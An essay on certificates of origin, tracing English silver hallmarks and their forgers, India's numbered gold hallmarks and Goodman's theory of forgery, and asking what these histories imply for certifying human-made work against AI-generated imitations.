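# What the history of hallmarks, wine appellations and art authentication shows about proving human origin against AI forgers

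## What a certificate of origin claims and how forgers attack it

A certificate of origin is a mark, document or digital record in which a person or organization vouches for where a thing came from, who made it or what it is made of. In this broad sense, the stamps on a silver spoon, the place name on a wine label and an expert's letter attributing a canvas to Vermeer are all certificates. Buyers rely on certificates because they cannot check the goods themselves, and forgers attack them for the same reason.

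This old practice has drawn new interest since AI systems began to produce text, pictures and voices that people often cannot tell from human work. Several groups now want to certify human work, or human beings, and they often take the silver trade as their model. The promoters of Trustmarc, a badge for digital publications, called for a hallmark for information in On Think Tanks' *How do you signal Trust to both humans and AI systems?* (2026). They plan to back each badge with a certificate in an online registry.

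### The parts of a certificate

Take a tablespoon on sale in London as sterling silver, meaning that silver makes up 925 parts in every thousand of its metal. That statement about the metal is the claim. A buyer cannot confirm it at the counter, because touch, taste and sight do not reveal which precious metal an object contains, according to the Goldsmiths’ Company's *A Field Guide to Hallmarking*. (The Goldsmiths' Company is the London craft body that runs one of Britain's four assay offices.)

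Confirming the metal's purity takes an assay, a test of the object itself that doesn't depend on trusting its papers or its seller. London's assayers now mostly fire X-rays at the metal and read its composition from the X-rays it gives off. This takes less than 30 seconds and does no damage, as the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Our Hallmarking Methods* explains, though assayers sometimes have to remove the surface layer to test the alloy underneath. The office's *The Hallmarking Process* describes an older assay for silver. A chemist weighs a scraping from the object, dissolves it in nitric acid and adds common salt in known amounts until all the silver has reacted. The quantity of salt gives the weight of silver to about one part in a thousand.

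The assay office is the issuer, the body that checks the claim and gives the certificate. The spoon's maker cannot be the issuer, because manufacturers and importers may not apply hallmarks themselves, according to Assay Office Birmingham's *Hallmarking Services*. If the spoon passes, the office applies the compulsory marks: the sponsor's initials, the number 925 and, for London, a leopard's head. If it fails, the office tests it again, and after a second failure usually marks it at a lower standard. The office can destroy the spoon as a last resort.

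A verifier is anyone who later relies on those marks, such as a dealer eighty years later who never met the maker. The dealer depends on the binding, which ties the certificate to this particular spoon. Here the binding is physical, because a punch or laser cuts the marks into the metal.

A register is the issuer's own list of what it has certified. For British silver, the closest equivalent is the list of sponsors' marks. Each firm that submits goods has a mark of two to five letters inside a shield, and no two firms share a mark at any one assay office, according to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Hallmarking Guidance Notes* (2022). A dealer can therefore look up whose mark a spoon bears, but not whether the office ever examined that spoon, because none of the marks is a serial number.

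### Five ways to cheat

Suppose now that a forger has a spoon of plated base metal and wants the price of silver for it.

The obvious way to attack a certificate of origin is to counterfeit the mark, for example by cutting a false punch with a leopard's head and striking it on a spoon. The spoon then looks certified, but no issuer certified it. An assay will expose the forgery, and checking the register may too if the forger invented the sponsor.

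A forger can also cut a genuine mark out of a small or damaged silver piece and set it into a base-metal spoon. Studying the mark won't expose this forgery, because the assay office really did strike it, but on a different object. Britain's *Hallmarking Act 1973*, as first passed, treated counterfeiting and transferring marks as separate offences. Section 6 made it a crime to counterfeit a die or mark with intent to defraud, and also to remove a mark in order to put it on another article. Both carried up to ten years in prison, as did knowingly supplying a counterfeit or keeping one without lawful excuse.

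Other forgers leave the object alone and falsify the register or the supporting records. They might register a non-existent firm as a sponsor, or write a false bill of sale that gives a spoon a more prestigious history. A verifier who checks the records then finds that they support the false claim.

Licensed participants can commit fraud without forging a mark or document. For example, a silversmith with a registered mark and a long clean record could send the assay office a packet of spoons that includes a few below standard. The law requires the office to test only a proportion of the articles, so some substandard spoons may come back with genuine hallmarks. If a tested spoon fails, the London office tests the whole packet, which limits this fraud but doesn't eliminate it.

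The last way is to sell the spoon with no mark and persuade the buyer that it is genuine. This works best where honest goods also lack marks. British law exempts silver under 7.78 grams, so a missing hallmark on a tiny salt spoon proves nothing. It also lets a dealer sell an older unmarked spoon as silver if the dealer can prove that the metal is up to standard and that the spoon was made before 1950, according to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Hallmarking Guidance Notes* (2016).

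### What a thing is and where it has been

That rule for old silver requires proof of both fineness and date. Any competent laboratory can measure a spoon's fineness at any time, without knowing who has owned it. But titrating the silver cannot show whether a smith finished the spoon in 1949 or 1951, so the dealer will need paperwork, or a style or maker's mark that fits the period.

A spoon that passes every test for sterling silver is sterling silver, even if a forger made it. Tests can't give the same guarantee about an object's history, such as where it was made, who made it, or whether a human did the work. The object may carry no traces of its past, and a skilled forger fakes the traces that people know to look for.

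Detecting a forgery can depend on the material it is written on. Early Music America's *Changing Attitudes About Musical Counterfeits* describes an entire "Schubert" symphony forged in the 1970s. At least one prominent scholar studied the music and judged it genuine, but chemical analysis of the paper proved otherwise. If the forger could have offered the same music as a computer file, there would have been no paper to analyse.

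### Goodman's two kinds of art

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard account of why notes and paint behave so differently. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he called a work autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". Painting is the plain case. A student who copies Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks* stroke for stroke has not made a Hopper, and if she sells it as one she is a forger. Goodman called the other arts allographic. The same student may write out Ezra Pound's poem "In a Station of the Metro", and what she has on her page is the poem, as genuine as any printed copy. The example comes from D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*

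Whether an art is autographic depends on whether it has a notation, a system that fixes which features a copy must share. A poem consists of certain words, punctuation and line breaks in a certain order, so if a copy gets those right, the ink, paper and copyist are irrelevant. Nobody can draw up such a list for a painting, since any feature of its surface might matter, so it can be identified only by its history. The number of copies doesn't determine whether a work is autographic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* gives the example of Rembrandt's etchings, which exist in many impressions but are still autographic because only prints from his own plate count as originals.

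Goodman insisted that a correctly spelled *Don Quixote* would still be *Don Quixote* if a "mad computer" had produced it by accident in 1976. He also held that in music there is "no such thing as a forgery of a known work". Musicology Now, the American Musicological Society's online platform, quotes that line and points out how awkward it makes the idea of musical forgery.

Texts and scores can still be fraudulent. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson distinguished referential forgery, in which someone passes off a copy as a particular existing work, from inventive forgery, in which someone passes off a new work under a false account of who made it. Aaron Meskin sets out the distinction in a workshop presentation on digital photographs. Goodman's argument rules out only referential forgery for texts. The false Schubert was an inventive forgery, and so is a novel that a language model wrote and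 a publisher sells as the work of a person.

Levinson also disputed the basis of Goodman's theory. He thought that identical texts by different authors could be different works with different meanings, so authorship is part of a work's identity. D'Cruz and Magnus try to reconcile the two views with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Moore. They separate the work as a structure, which any matching copy shares, from the work as a product of a particular history. In their view, allographic arts have both kinds of work, while paintings have only the second. This dispute matters for aesthetics but does not help a verifier. Even if Levinson is right that the author's identity is essential to a novel, the verifier has only a string of characters to examine, and a human or an AI could have produced it.

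### Why human origin is a hard claim

Digital images can be in the same position. D'Cruz and Magnus imagine three files that happen to match pixel for pixel, so they look identical on screen. Somebody in Canada doodled the first in a drawing program, a computer in China generated the second at random, and a tourist in San Francisco took the third as a photograph of fog. Cameras usually add data such as the time and shutter speed to the file, but this doesn't change how the picture looks. D'Cruz and Magnus count digital images as allographic, but admit that they disagree with each other about photographs, where the link to the scene in front of the lens seems to be part of what matters.

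That link gives photographs one practical advantage. Kherraz (2025) notes in *On-Device Watermarking* that real pictures and sound recordings begin at a physical sensor, and he proposes a chip that would cryptographically sign the data the moment it becomes digital. The signature would bind a claim about the file's history to the file at the only time a device can record that history. Text has no such sensor. Even watching a person type every word would reveal little about who composed the text, because the person could be copying a machine's paragraph. In the case of the student and her Pound, D'Cruz and Magnus likewise argue that a handwritten copy is evidence of penmanship but not of poetic ability. AI-text detectors look for clues in the wording itself, but Kherraz cites tests in which repeated paraphrasing defeated a wide range of them.

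It is also unclear what a "human-made" certificate would claim. *In Transparency We Trust?*, by the Mozilla researchers Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), places content on a spectrum from raw human work to wholly AI-made work. An essay that its author has run through a grammar checker falls in between, as does one that a paraphrasing tool has completely rewritten. Sterling silver must contain at least 925 parts silver per thousand, and an assayer can test whether a spoon meets that threshold. An issuer of "human-made" certificates has to choose a threshold and then find a way to measure against it.

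### The forger's calculation

Whether anyone bothers to forge a certificate depends on money as well as on tests. A simple model says that forging pays when

a·V > C + q·F

where a is the chance that verifiers accept the forgery, V the gain if they do, C the cost of making it, q the chance of punishment and F the size of the penalty.

Suppose a forger can sell a plated spoon for £60 more with a false hallmark, and half of buyers accept the mark. The expected gain is £30. The spoon and the punch-work cost £12, and a 1 in 50 chance of a £500 penalty adds an expected £10, so the forgery is profitable. If more buyers used an X-ray machine and acceptance fell to 30%, the expected gain would drop to £18, less than the £22 cost, and the trade would stop. Doubling the penalty would also stop it, as would a hallmark that cost £9 more to imitate.

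In *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (2008), the economist Gary Richardson argues that medieval manufacturers had to rely heavily on that last remedy. Pewter could hold up to 40% lead, which cost half as much as the proper metals, so a dishonest pewterer could save up to 20%. A clothmaker who used coarse wool saved about 15%. F was small because English courts did not protect trademarks until the 1700s, and a guild could sue over inferior goods sold under its name but not over a perfect copy.

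In Richardson's account, guilds responded first by policing their own members. London's pewterers decided in 1348 that three or four members should oversee everyone's alloys, with expulsion for a third offence. Guilds then sold goods with conspicuous traits that outsiders could copy only at great cost. Good pewter rang at a particular pitch when tapped with a spoon. Each cloth town wove to its own length and width, set by the size of its looms and other equipment. When the merchants of Douai asked the king of England to admit cloth of their usual measure, they argued that altering the equipment would mean great expense and loss. Damascus steel had a wavy pattern that came from impurities in southern Indian ore and from methods that the city's smiths kept secret.

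The evidence that buyers paid for origin is fairly good. In 1408–09 the English royal wardrobe bought dyed broadcloths of one size from several towns, at prices from £6 to £10½. The town is the only other difference in the records, though the cloths may have differed in ways the clerks did not write down. The evidence that the traits kept forgers out is weaker. Richardson himself reports that when researchers analysed swords that scholars had taken for classic Damascus blades, one in four turned out to be counterfeit. An expensive trait may have put off many forgers, but some still made blades good enough to mislead scholars centuries later.

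Fluent, well-informed writing used to be costly to produce because it took somebody hours. Generative AI has cut that cost to almost nothing, which also raises a forger's chance of success, because someone who could afford one attempt can now afford hundreds. If each attempt independently passes with probability a and one success is enough, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Suppose the invented £60 prize and £10 of expected punishment stay the same, but the test is so strict that only 1 fake in 50 passes. A single try then brings in £1.20 on average, while a hundred tries succeed 87% of the time and bring in about £52. At 5p each, the hundred tries cost £5 at most, so a forger who generates text comes out well ahead. A forger making spoons at £12 each could spend up to £1,200 on a hundred tries for the same £60 prize.

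This sum assumes that rejections are free and that the risk of punishment stays the same however often the forger tries. If every attempt instead carries its own 1 in 50 chance of the £500 penalty, each one costs the forger an average of £10.05 and brings in £1.20, so repeated attempts only add to the expected loss. An issuer that wants to deter cheap forgery therefore has to know who is submitting and keep a record of who has failed. Even that does not help if the test is public, because a forger can run it privately, discard the failures and submit only a text that has already passed.

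## English hallmarks and the silversmiths who evaded them

Official marks have been compulsory on English silver since 1300, and silversmiths have been evading them for nearly as long. Parliament and the Goldsmiths' Company responded by adding marks, redrawing them and raising the penalties. The marks became a fairly reliable guide to the silver's purity, but a much less reliable one to its age and maker, which collectors later paid for.

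### Where the marks came from

In 1238 Henry III ordered the mayor and aldermen of London to choose six goldsmiths to supervise the craft, according to the London Assay Office's *History of Hallmarking*. Edward I's statute of 1300 made sterling the standard for silver and required the guardians of the craft to go from shop to shop testing the goldsmiths' work. They struck a leopard's head on work that passed, and no silver vessel could lawfully leave its maker's hands without that mark.

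A buyer who saw the leopard's head on a cup knew that somebody had tested it, but not who had made it. In 1363 an ordinance of Edward III also required a maker's mark, so a warden who found a substandard cup could trace it to a workshop.

The testers were still anonymous. Parliament addressed this in 1478 by making the Goldsmiths' Company liable for penalties whenever its Keeper of the Touch, the warden in charge of testing and marking, passed substandard wares. In response, the Company hired a Common Assayer to test wares at Goldsmiths' Hall under the warden's supervision. The word "hallmark" probably comes from this move to the Hall. The Company also began to strike a letter that changed every year, so that anyone holding a faulty cup could tell which warden had been responsible.

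The yearly letter had a useful side effect. At a trial in 1899, which *The Trial of Charles Twinam, Silversmith* reproduces, the assay office's chief officer explained that the Company kept its lion and leopard punches from year to year but destroyed the date punch every 28 May, while the wardens watched. A thief could therefore never steal a genuine punch for a past year. (The lion had joined the other marks in 1544, for reasons that no official record explains.)

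A Victorian article in Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, available at Dickens Journals Online, describes how the provincial assay offices tested silver. The assayer scraped eight grains from every troy pound, or one part in 720. He locked half the scrapings in a box and tested the rest, so his work could be checked later. If a piece fell short of the standard, he broke it up and charged the owner sixpence an ounce for the assay.

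The offices did this even to important customers. Matthew Boulton, the manufacturer who had campaigned for an assay office in Birmingham, was the first to send it silver when it opened in August 1773. He was also the first to have silver returned smashed, according to Revolutionary Players' *Hallmarking and the Work of Birmingham Assay Office*. The Goldsmiths' Company had opposed the new office, but a House of Commons inquiry overruled it and found that the Company's own assay office had made some errors.

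In the 1690s silversmiths were melting down so much coin to make plate that Parliament raised the standard for plate to 95.84% silver, above that of the coins. From 1697 plate made to the new standard was marked with a seated Britannia and a lion's head instead of the usual lion and leopard. The sterling standard returned in 1720, and the higher Britannia standard became optional.

### The duty dodgers

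The act that restored the sterling standard also taxed silver plate, at sixpence per troy ounce from 1 June 1720. According to David McKinley's *The Background to "Duty Dodgers"*, each silversmith sent in a list of his newly hallmarked wares, Excise officers weighed them at his workshop, and he then had up to six weeks to pay. Because the tax fell only on plate that an assay office had marked, a silversmith could avoid it by not sending his wares to be marked.

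Some silversmiths, including Paul de Lamerie, left pieces unmarked. Others struck their own maker's mark several times so that a careless buyer would mistake the row of stamps for a hallmark. The most common way to fake a hallmark was to cut genuine marks out of an old or small piece and solder them into a new one, which collectors call a duty dodger.

A silversmith owed 12s 6d in duty on a new 25-ounce coffee pot, but he could avoid it by using the marks from an old dish. The fine was £500, and later offenders risked transportation, so the trick made sense only if he thought his chance of punishment was below about 1 in 800. McKinley thinks the practice was fairly widespread, so a good many silversmiths must have thought the risk was that low.

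Testing the metal often won't expose a duty dodger, because a man avoiding tax had no particular reason to skimp on the silver. A serial number, of the kind India now puts on gold, would have let a buyer ask the office whether it had marked a coffee pot or a salver. Without one, the evidence is mostly the position of the marks. The London Assay Office's *Antique Silver and the Law*, a guide for dealers, explains that eighteenth-century assayers generally marked salvers in a straight line or a gentle curve, and coffee pots either in a line beside the handle or in a cluster underneath. A disc from a small salver, soldered into the base of a pot, therefore has its marks in the wrong arrangement. The foot of the pot may hide the disc's edge, but the marks often look distorted, and the lid may have no marks at all. Sometimes the dates clash, as on a pot of about 1720 with marks of 1700 set into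 its base. McKinley also advises breathing on the silver, because the condensation shows the seam.

McKinley describes another coffee pot whose marks are enough to prove the fraud. The Goldsmiths' Company had planned to give all its punches new outlines when a reformed hallmarking law took effect in 1739. The bill was late, so on 6 June the Company introduced that year's date letter in the old outline, a "heater" shield shaped like the base of a flat iron. On 18 July it switched to indented outlines. The date letter on the base of the pot is in a heater shield and dates from before 1739, but the lion and the leopard have indented outlines. The assay office struck all its marks on a piece in the same year, so it could not have produced that combination. Somebody took the marks from at least two other pieces and finished the pot after July 1739.

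De Lamerie was the most famous English goldsmith of the century, and he was repeatedly in trouble with the Company. According to Ellenor Alcorn's *Beyond the Maker's Mark* (2006), the Company accused him in 1715 of helping foreign goldsmiths who had no mark of their own. He bought their plate, swore that it was his, and sold it back at the same price once the office had marked it. The Company fined him £20, about two years' wages for a labourer. In 1726 its officers tried to stop a cargo of silver bound for Russia that included 4,108 unmarked ounces, about half of them supplied by De Lamerie. The duty on the unmarked silver would have been a little over £100. The exporter, Robert Dingley, kept the officers occupied in the Vine Tavern until the ship had gone.

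The 1715 case was insider fraud, and it also makes a maker's mark weaker evidence of who made a piece. Alcorn prefers the term "sponsor's mark", because the mark identifies whoever took responsibility for a piece at the Hall. She says nobody knows how much of the silver bearing de Lamerie's mark he designed or made himself.

In the 1730s the Company elected a committee to draft a new hallmarking law, and de Lamerie was a member. Neither McKinley nor Alcorn explains why he was chosen, though he knew hallmarking well. He became the Company's Second Warden in the 1740s. The committee's bill reached the Commons in February 1738 and became law in June 1739. It set out what silversmiths had to submit, the Company's charges, the exemptions and the penalties. It also required every goldsmith to destroy his punch and register a new one, with his initials in a new style of lettering. After that, an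 old-style maker's mark beside a new date letter was a reason to question a piece. The change also cleared up some confusion over the form of makers' marks, and the Company hoped it would help to detect counterfeits.

Parliament made counterfeiting a hallmark punishable by death in 1757. The tax, which had been hard to collect, ended the next year, so silversmiths no longer had a reason to make duty dodgers. These changes came too close together to separate their effects. The duty returned in 1784 with its own stamp, the sovereign's head, and people began to forge that as well. In 1821 prosecutors charged the silversmith William Weston with selling six spoons whose forged mark cheated the king of duty, according to *The Trial of William Weston, Master Silversmith*. In 1833 an Old Bailey jury acquitted the spoon-maker William Treen of forging the king's head, The Spectator reported.

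The London marks changed in 1822 without any public announcement. The leopard lost its crown, and the lion no longer faced the viewer. A forger who missed the change would keep striking crowned leopards beside the new date letters. The London Assay Office says the change was probably meant to catch forgers, but it names nobody who was caught.

### Copied marks and what exposes them

A forger who doesn't want to cut up old silver has to copy the marks, and each method of copying leaves its own traces. The London Assay Office explains in its guide for dealers that some silversmiths used soft punches from about 1730 to 1750. They heated a metal with a lower melting point than silver, pressed it into a genuine set of marks, let it cool and used it as a punch on new wares. The punch was softer than steel, so the marks came out shallow and blurred. Many such pieces carry the mark of Edward Feline,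 which is usually much sharper than the other marks because he could lawfully own that punch.

Other forgers took a mould from a genuine fork, marks included, and cast copies. Cast marks look grainy and poorly defined. Copies from the same mould also have their marks in exactly the same place, which never happened when an assayer struck a set of forks by hand. Electroforming, which builds up metal inside a mould, can reproduce an outer surface perfectly, but the back is harder to get right. One electroformed copy of the Mostyn Salt reproduces the Elizabethan hallmarks but has a telltale granular interior.

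Marks struck with false steel punches are the hardest to detect. In the second half of the twentieth century, pieces with these marks sold for tens of thousands of pounds, and some of the fake early spoons were good enough to affect the whole spoon market. Dealers can compare a suspect mark with impressions of the genuine punches, which the Company preserved on metal plates. But the difference can be minute, so the guide recommends looking at the whole object, because hundreds of years of wear are extremely hard to fake.

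Some transferred marks leave no seam. Forgers make cream jugs in a late eighteenth-century style, with a square plinth, and use the stem of a genuine teaspoon as one side of the plinth. McKinley recognises these by the layout of the marks. Teaspoons of the period had no leopard's head, and the frame around the lion had a slightly different base. But he admits that the rules have exceptions, and cites a 1789 muffineer (a small caster for sprinkling sugar or spice) with its marks in the reverse of the usual order. The librarian at Goldsmiths' Hall did not find it suspicious, and McKinley can't explain the reversal.

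The most common illegal silver on the market may have no false marks. Someone adds a small figure to the handle of an eighteenth-century tablespoon and sells it as an apostle spoon. The bowl and the marks may both be genuine, but the assay office certified the spoon before it was altered.

### Lyon and Twinam

Almost nobody outside Goldsmiths' Hall could read the date letters until 1853, when Octavius Morgan published the first successful table of them. Until then people mostly treated old silver as metal, to melt down when money was short or fashions changed. Once collectors could date a spoon to the year, they paid more for older pieces, a shift Trevor Downes describes in his notes to Reginald Foster's *Spurious Marks on English Silver* (1899). The Company had introduced the letters to identify negligent wardens, but they now served as certificates of age, which made them worth forging.

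On 25 July 1898 detectives and assay officials searched the premises of Reuben Lyon, a dealer in High Holborn, and took away more than 300 pieces of modern silver with forged or transferred marks. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in February 1899 that the Company had not prosecuted Lyon because its lawyers saw too little evidence of guilty knowledge. The forgeries were very skilful, and nothing showed that he had made or ordered them. The Company instead sued him for a penalty of £10 on each article. He paid over £3,000 and left the trade. Because he had paid, the Company had no power to advertise his name.

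Downes gives another reason for preferring the £10 penalties. The 1844 act allowed up to fourteen years in prison for counterfeiting or transferring a mark, and juries were often unwilling to convict anyone who faced that. Still, Hansard lists four other men sentenced for hallmark offences in 1897 and 1898, to terms ranging from twelve months to five years, though one had pleaded guilty.

In March 1899 police searched the home of Charles Twinam, a journeyman silversmith in Holloway. In a kitchen cupboard they found a padlocked box of steel punches for the lion, the crowned leopard's head, the king's head and old date letters. They found another forty or fifty punches upstairs, and 222 spoons and 72 forks with forged marks in the house. Twinam said a travelling dealer had left the punches with him in a parcel fourteen years earlier and that he had never used them. But some of the punches were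 moist with oil, and the goldsmith James Garrard testified that some of the silver was less than two months old. The jury found Twinam guilty of possessing the punches with intent to defraud, and the court sentenced him to five years' penal servitude.

The assay office had come across his work before. A pawnbroker testified that about four years earlier he had sent some of Twinam's "antique" silver for sale and learned that its marks were forged. He told Twinam that the information came from the assay office. Twinam denied it, and the evidence doesn't explain why the matter went no further.

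Later accounts disagree about what the case established. The Antiques Trade Gazette reports that Twinam was convicted of supplying Lyon's fakes, but the charge concerned only the punches. Timothy Schroder, in the Goldsmiths' Company's *Smoking guns and instruments of deception*, writes that nobody ever found the punches, but the trial record lists them by number. A link between the men is plausible, because Twinam's punches included the makers' initials WB, SM, WS and GS, which account for about 330 of some 500 wares in the Company's published list of forged marks. But according to Downes the list drew on both seizures, so the overlap shows only that Twinam was a major producer.

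Downes also doubts that the Company got everything right. Its staff knew the current marks well but seldom needed the old ones, some registers were missing, and time was short. They may have condemned some genuine pieces. The Company melted the seized silver to cover its costs, so nobody can check.

### A committee of experts

Today a standing committee, the Goldsmiths' Hallmark Authentication Committee, judges old silver. It was founded in 1939 as the Antique Plate Committee. According to the Goldsmiths' Company (*Goldsmiths' Hallmark Authentication Committee*), its dozen members include dealers, restorers, academics and collectors, and they meet four times a year. Before each meeting the assay office takes a small sample of metal from every article and analyses it with a spectrometer, which heats the sample until its elements give off light and measures how much of each is present. Refining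 has changed over the centuries, so old and modern silver contain different traces of other metals. The office compares the result with samples from silver of known date in the Company's collection, and compares the marks with the mark plates.

If the committee decides that the marks are false, the office cancels them by striking them through and stamps a case number on the piece. Any later buyer can see the cancelled marks. The owner can then have the piece assayed and, if the metal is good enough, hallmarked as new, according to the London Assay Office's *Notice of Procedure for Dealing with Gold or Silver Articles*.

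Committee members also look out for suspect pieces in sale catalogues. Charles Truman writes in the Goldsmiths' Company's *Counterfeit cases* that in May 2008 a dealer alerted two of them to an auction of more than 120 bosun's calls, the whistles sailors use to pipe officers aboard. Three or four together would have been normal. Two of the whistles bore the mark of Paul Storr, a celebrated silversmith not known for making whistles, and at least one had the small extra mark of a workman who made cutlery. The members doubted 50 of the 88 whistles with British and Irish hallmarks. Somebody had cut marks from old dessert knives and used them as the keel, the flat strip along the bottom of each whistle. Spectrometer tests confirmed this by showing that the keels were as old as their hallmarks and the other parts were modern metal.

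### Cheap pieces as cover

The whistles carried estimates of only about £200, apart from the supposedly early or rare ones, which had higher estimates. Most of the other forgers also chose modest goods, as Foster noticed in 1899. The great majority of the dates on the seized silver fell in the reign of George III, chiefly 1760 to 1809. Foster reasoned that earlier dates would have brought higher prices, but that buyers examine expensive things more closely. Genuine Georgian silver was also common, so another cream jug from the period did not stand out.

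Some of Twinam's contemporaries, and probably Twinam himself, relied on this and got careless. Many of the seized spoons and tongs had no date letter at all. Others had date letters between 1759 and 1784 but a maker's mark like that of John Lias, who did not register his until 1799.

The deMatteo workshop in New York took the same approach in the early twentieth century. William G. deMatteo made reproductions of English silver and sometimes added false hallmarks, apparently to order for one or two dealers who sold the pieces as genuine. In January 2024 his grandson Chip, also a silversmith, brought 42 of the punches used for the false marks to Goldsmiths' Hall, along with a mug and a small salver marked 1759 and 1787. Schroder says that such wares escaped suspicion because they were ordinary. The marks would once have passed easily, but good photographs of genuine ones now make them fairly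 simple to spot. The committee can also use the punches to link a suspect piece to the workshop.

In July 1985 Christie's sold a gold spoon and fork, marked for William Mathew and 1689, to the dealers Spink for £48,000. Spink's client asked Goldsmiths' Hall to examine them, and they turned out to be a few months old, according to the Antiques Trade Gazette's *Then now the Ashley-Russell fakes saga* (2017). Peter Ashley-Russell had made them from melted gold coins. He went to prison for 21 months in 1986.

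Ashley-Russell's next fakes were mostly cheaper. In 2002 two auction houses and a West Country dealer sent the committee ten doubtful marrow scoops and trefid spoons (spoons with a three-lobed end). Police did not raid his house in east London until spring 2007. The Antiques Trade Gazette's *Biggest silver forger in decades brought to justice* counts 55 false punches from the bedroom workshop, and Truman counts 53. Ashley-Russell had also sharpened worn marks on genuine old spoons and turned other spoons into forks, which sell for more. People who handled the pieces found them very convincing, and experts grew suspicious only when they could compare the engraving and marks on a whole group.

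The case covered 39 pieces. Ashley-Russell valued them at about £5,000, and the prosecution's expert put them at £20,000, or roughly £500 each. In September 2008 the court sentenced him to three years. Truman estimates Ashley-Russell had made about 450 pieces. That figure seems to come from his eBay account, where he is thought to have offered more than 450 items. The police never examined the account because that would have required a costly High Court application.

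Truman, the Gazette and the London Assay Office's *Information on the case relating to Peter Ashley-Russell* all cite a Forgery Act of 2006 in this case, but no such act exists. The main forgery statute is the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Forgery and Counterfeiting* sets out. The intended statute was probably the Fraud Act 2006, which makes it a crime to possess or make articles for use in fraud. It came into force on 15 January 2007, a few months before the raid, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006*. None of the three accounts quotes the indictment, so this is an inference.

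### How well each claim held

The hallmark's claim about purity has held up well against these forgers, mainly because most of them had little reason to use substandard silver. A faker of antique spoons profits from their supposed age, so saving a little on the metal would be foolish. The assay office's guide to the Ashley-Russell fakes notes lower-standard silver in only one of the forty pieces it illustrates, though it gives no test results for the others.

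The wrong metal can expose a false date. In 2002 an auction house in Dorchester sold a bowl and ewer for £90,000 as Britannia silver from the reign of George I. The buyer returned them after tests showed they were only sterling, which is less pure. Any competent assayer could have discovered that. If the forger had used purer silver, the case would have depended on the committee's reference samples and its members' judgement.

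Sellers can undermine the purity claim without forging marks, by ignoring the hallmarking system. In February 2026 a Camden Market trader pleaded guilty after officials seized 980 pieces of unhallmarked silver jewellery worth £106,050, according to the Goldsmiths' Company's *Camden Market trader pleads guilty to £100,000 of illegal silver* (2026). She was fined £600 and paid about £2,030 including costs and a surcharge, or 2% of the goods' value. The Company does not report whether any of the jewellery was below standard.

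Claims about age and maker were much less reliable. De Lamerie's mark did not reliably show who made a piece, even when he struck it himself. The assay office testified that Twinam's punches were good enough to deceive a fairly experienced person, and Ashley-Russell was still selling five years after experts first saw his spoons. Forgers were discovered when they sold too many similar things, priced something high enough for the buyer to seek advice, or left their tools where someone could find them. Those who did none of these things may never have been noticed.

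That makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate for either claim. The accounts of the 1773 inquiry and of the modern committee don't give figures for how often hallmarked silver was substandard or what share of the submitted antiques proved false. McKinley calls duty-dodging widespread but gives no count. Schroder doesn't know how many deMatteo pieces are in circulation, and the whereabouts of much of what Ashley-Russell sold online remain unknown.

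## India's numbered gold hallmarks

An English silver mark identifies a firm and an assay office, but not the individual piece. India now puts a unique number on every hallmarked piece of gold. Buyers can enter it in a phone app to see which jeweller submitted the piece and which assay centre tested it. But anyone with a laser engraver can copy a genuine number onto other jewellery.

The Bureau of Indian Standards, the government's standards body, has run gold hallmarking since 2000. The scheme was voluntary at first. In 2001 the Bureau tested 120 unhallmarked pieces from eight cities, and 89% were less pure than the seller claimed. In 2006 it tested 162 pieces from sixteen cities, and 90% failed, with an average shortfall of 13.5%. Both results appear in the parliamentary report *Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS)* (Standing Committee on Food, Consumer Affairs and Public Distribution, 2023).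 The government made hallmarking compulsory in 256 districts on 23 June 2021, and hallmarks began to carry numbers on 1 July.

### How a ring gets its number

Before July 2021, a gold hallmark consisted of the Bureau of Indian Standards' logo, the purity, the assay centre's mark and the jeweller's mark. According to the Bureau's *Hallmarking of Gold Jewellery & Artefacts* (2022), every piece in a jeweller's consignment carried the same four marks, and the Bureau came to regard them as "prone to be misused". A forger who copied one set could stamp it on any number of rings, and, as with English silver, a buyer could look up the firms behind the marks but not the individual ring.

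Now the jeweller files a request online and sends the jewellery to a recognised centre, usually a private laboratory. The centre weighs the pieces and screens them with X-rays. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Revised Guidelines for Recognition & Operation of Assaying & Hallmarking Centres* (2026), it returns any that read more than 5 parts per thousand below the declared purity. The staff then take a sample for fire assay, which separates the gold from the other metals for weighing. If the sample passes, the Bureau's server generates a six-character code of letters and digits, the Hallmark Unique Identification number (HUID), for each article. The centre lasers the code onto the metal beside the Bureau's logo and a purity grade such as 22K916, which means 22 carats, or 916 parts of gold per thousand.

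Each earring in a pair gets its own code, as does any detachable part. The marks can be half a millimetre high, so shops have to keep a magnifying glass for customers. The Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi reported in October 2026 that the government had raised the centre's fee from 45 rupees an article to 75.

Each ring has its own number, but the centre usually fire-assays only a sample from each batch of similar articles. A valid code therefore means that the ring was in a batch that passed.

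The government also had to retire the old marks, since forgers could otherwise have kept using them. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs' *Sale of hallmarked gold jewelry or gold artefacts* (2023) announced that jewellers could not sell hallmarked gold without a code after 31 March 2023.

### Copying a valid number

A forger can make up a number. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits allow 36⁶ codes, about 2.18 billion. The centres had marked about 600 million gold articles by March 2026, so if the server uses every character and never reissues a code, more than a quarter of invented codes would match a real piece of jewellery. The app will probably show a different article, such as a chain when the forger is selling a ring, but a buyer who only checks that the number exists may not notice.

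Copying the code from a genuine ring is more reliable. The forger engraves it on other rings of the same type and marked purity. The engraving is counterfeit, but the certificate behind the number is real, so this is a kind of transferred mark. The English duty dodgers had to cut up an old dish to get its marks and could use them only once, whereas a forger can copy a number onto a hundred rings without damaging the genuine one.

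Representatives of the jewellery trade told the parliamentary committee that jewellery with fake codes was circulating, and asked for a mark that nobody could duplicate, like the security features of a banknote. The Department of Consumer Affairs replied that the whole workflow in the centres was now automated, so officials could verify that each piece had gone through every step. Automation makes it harder for a centre to issue a number without doing the tests, but it doesn't stop a forger from copying a number already issued.

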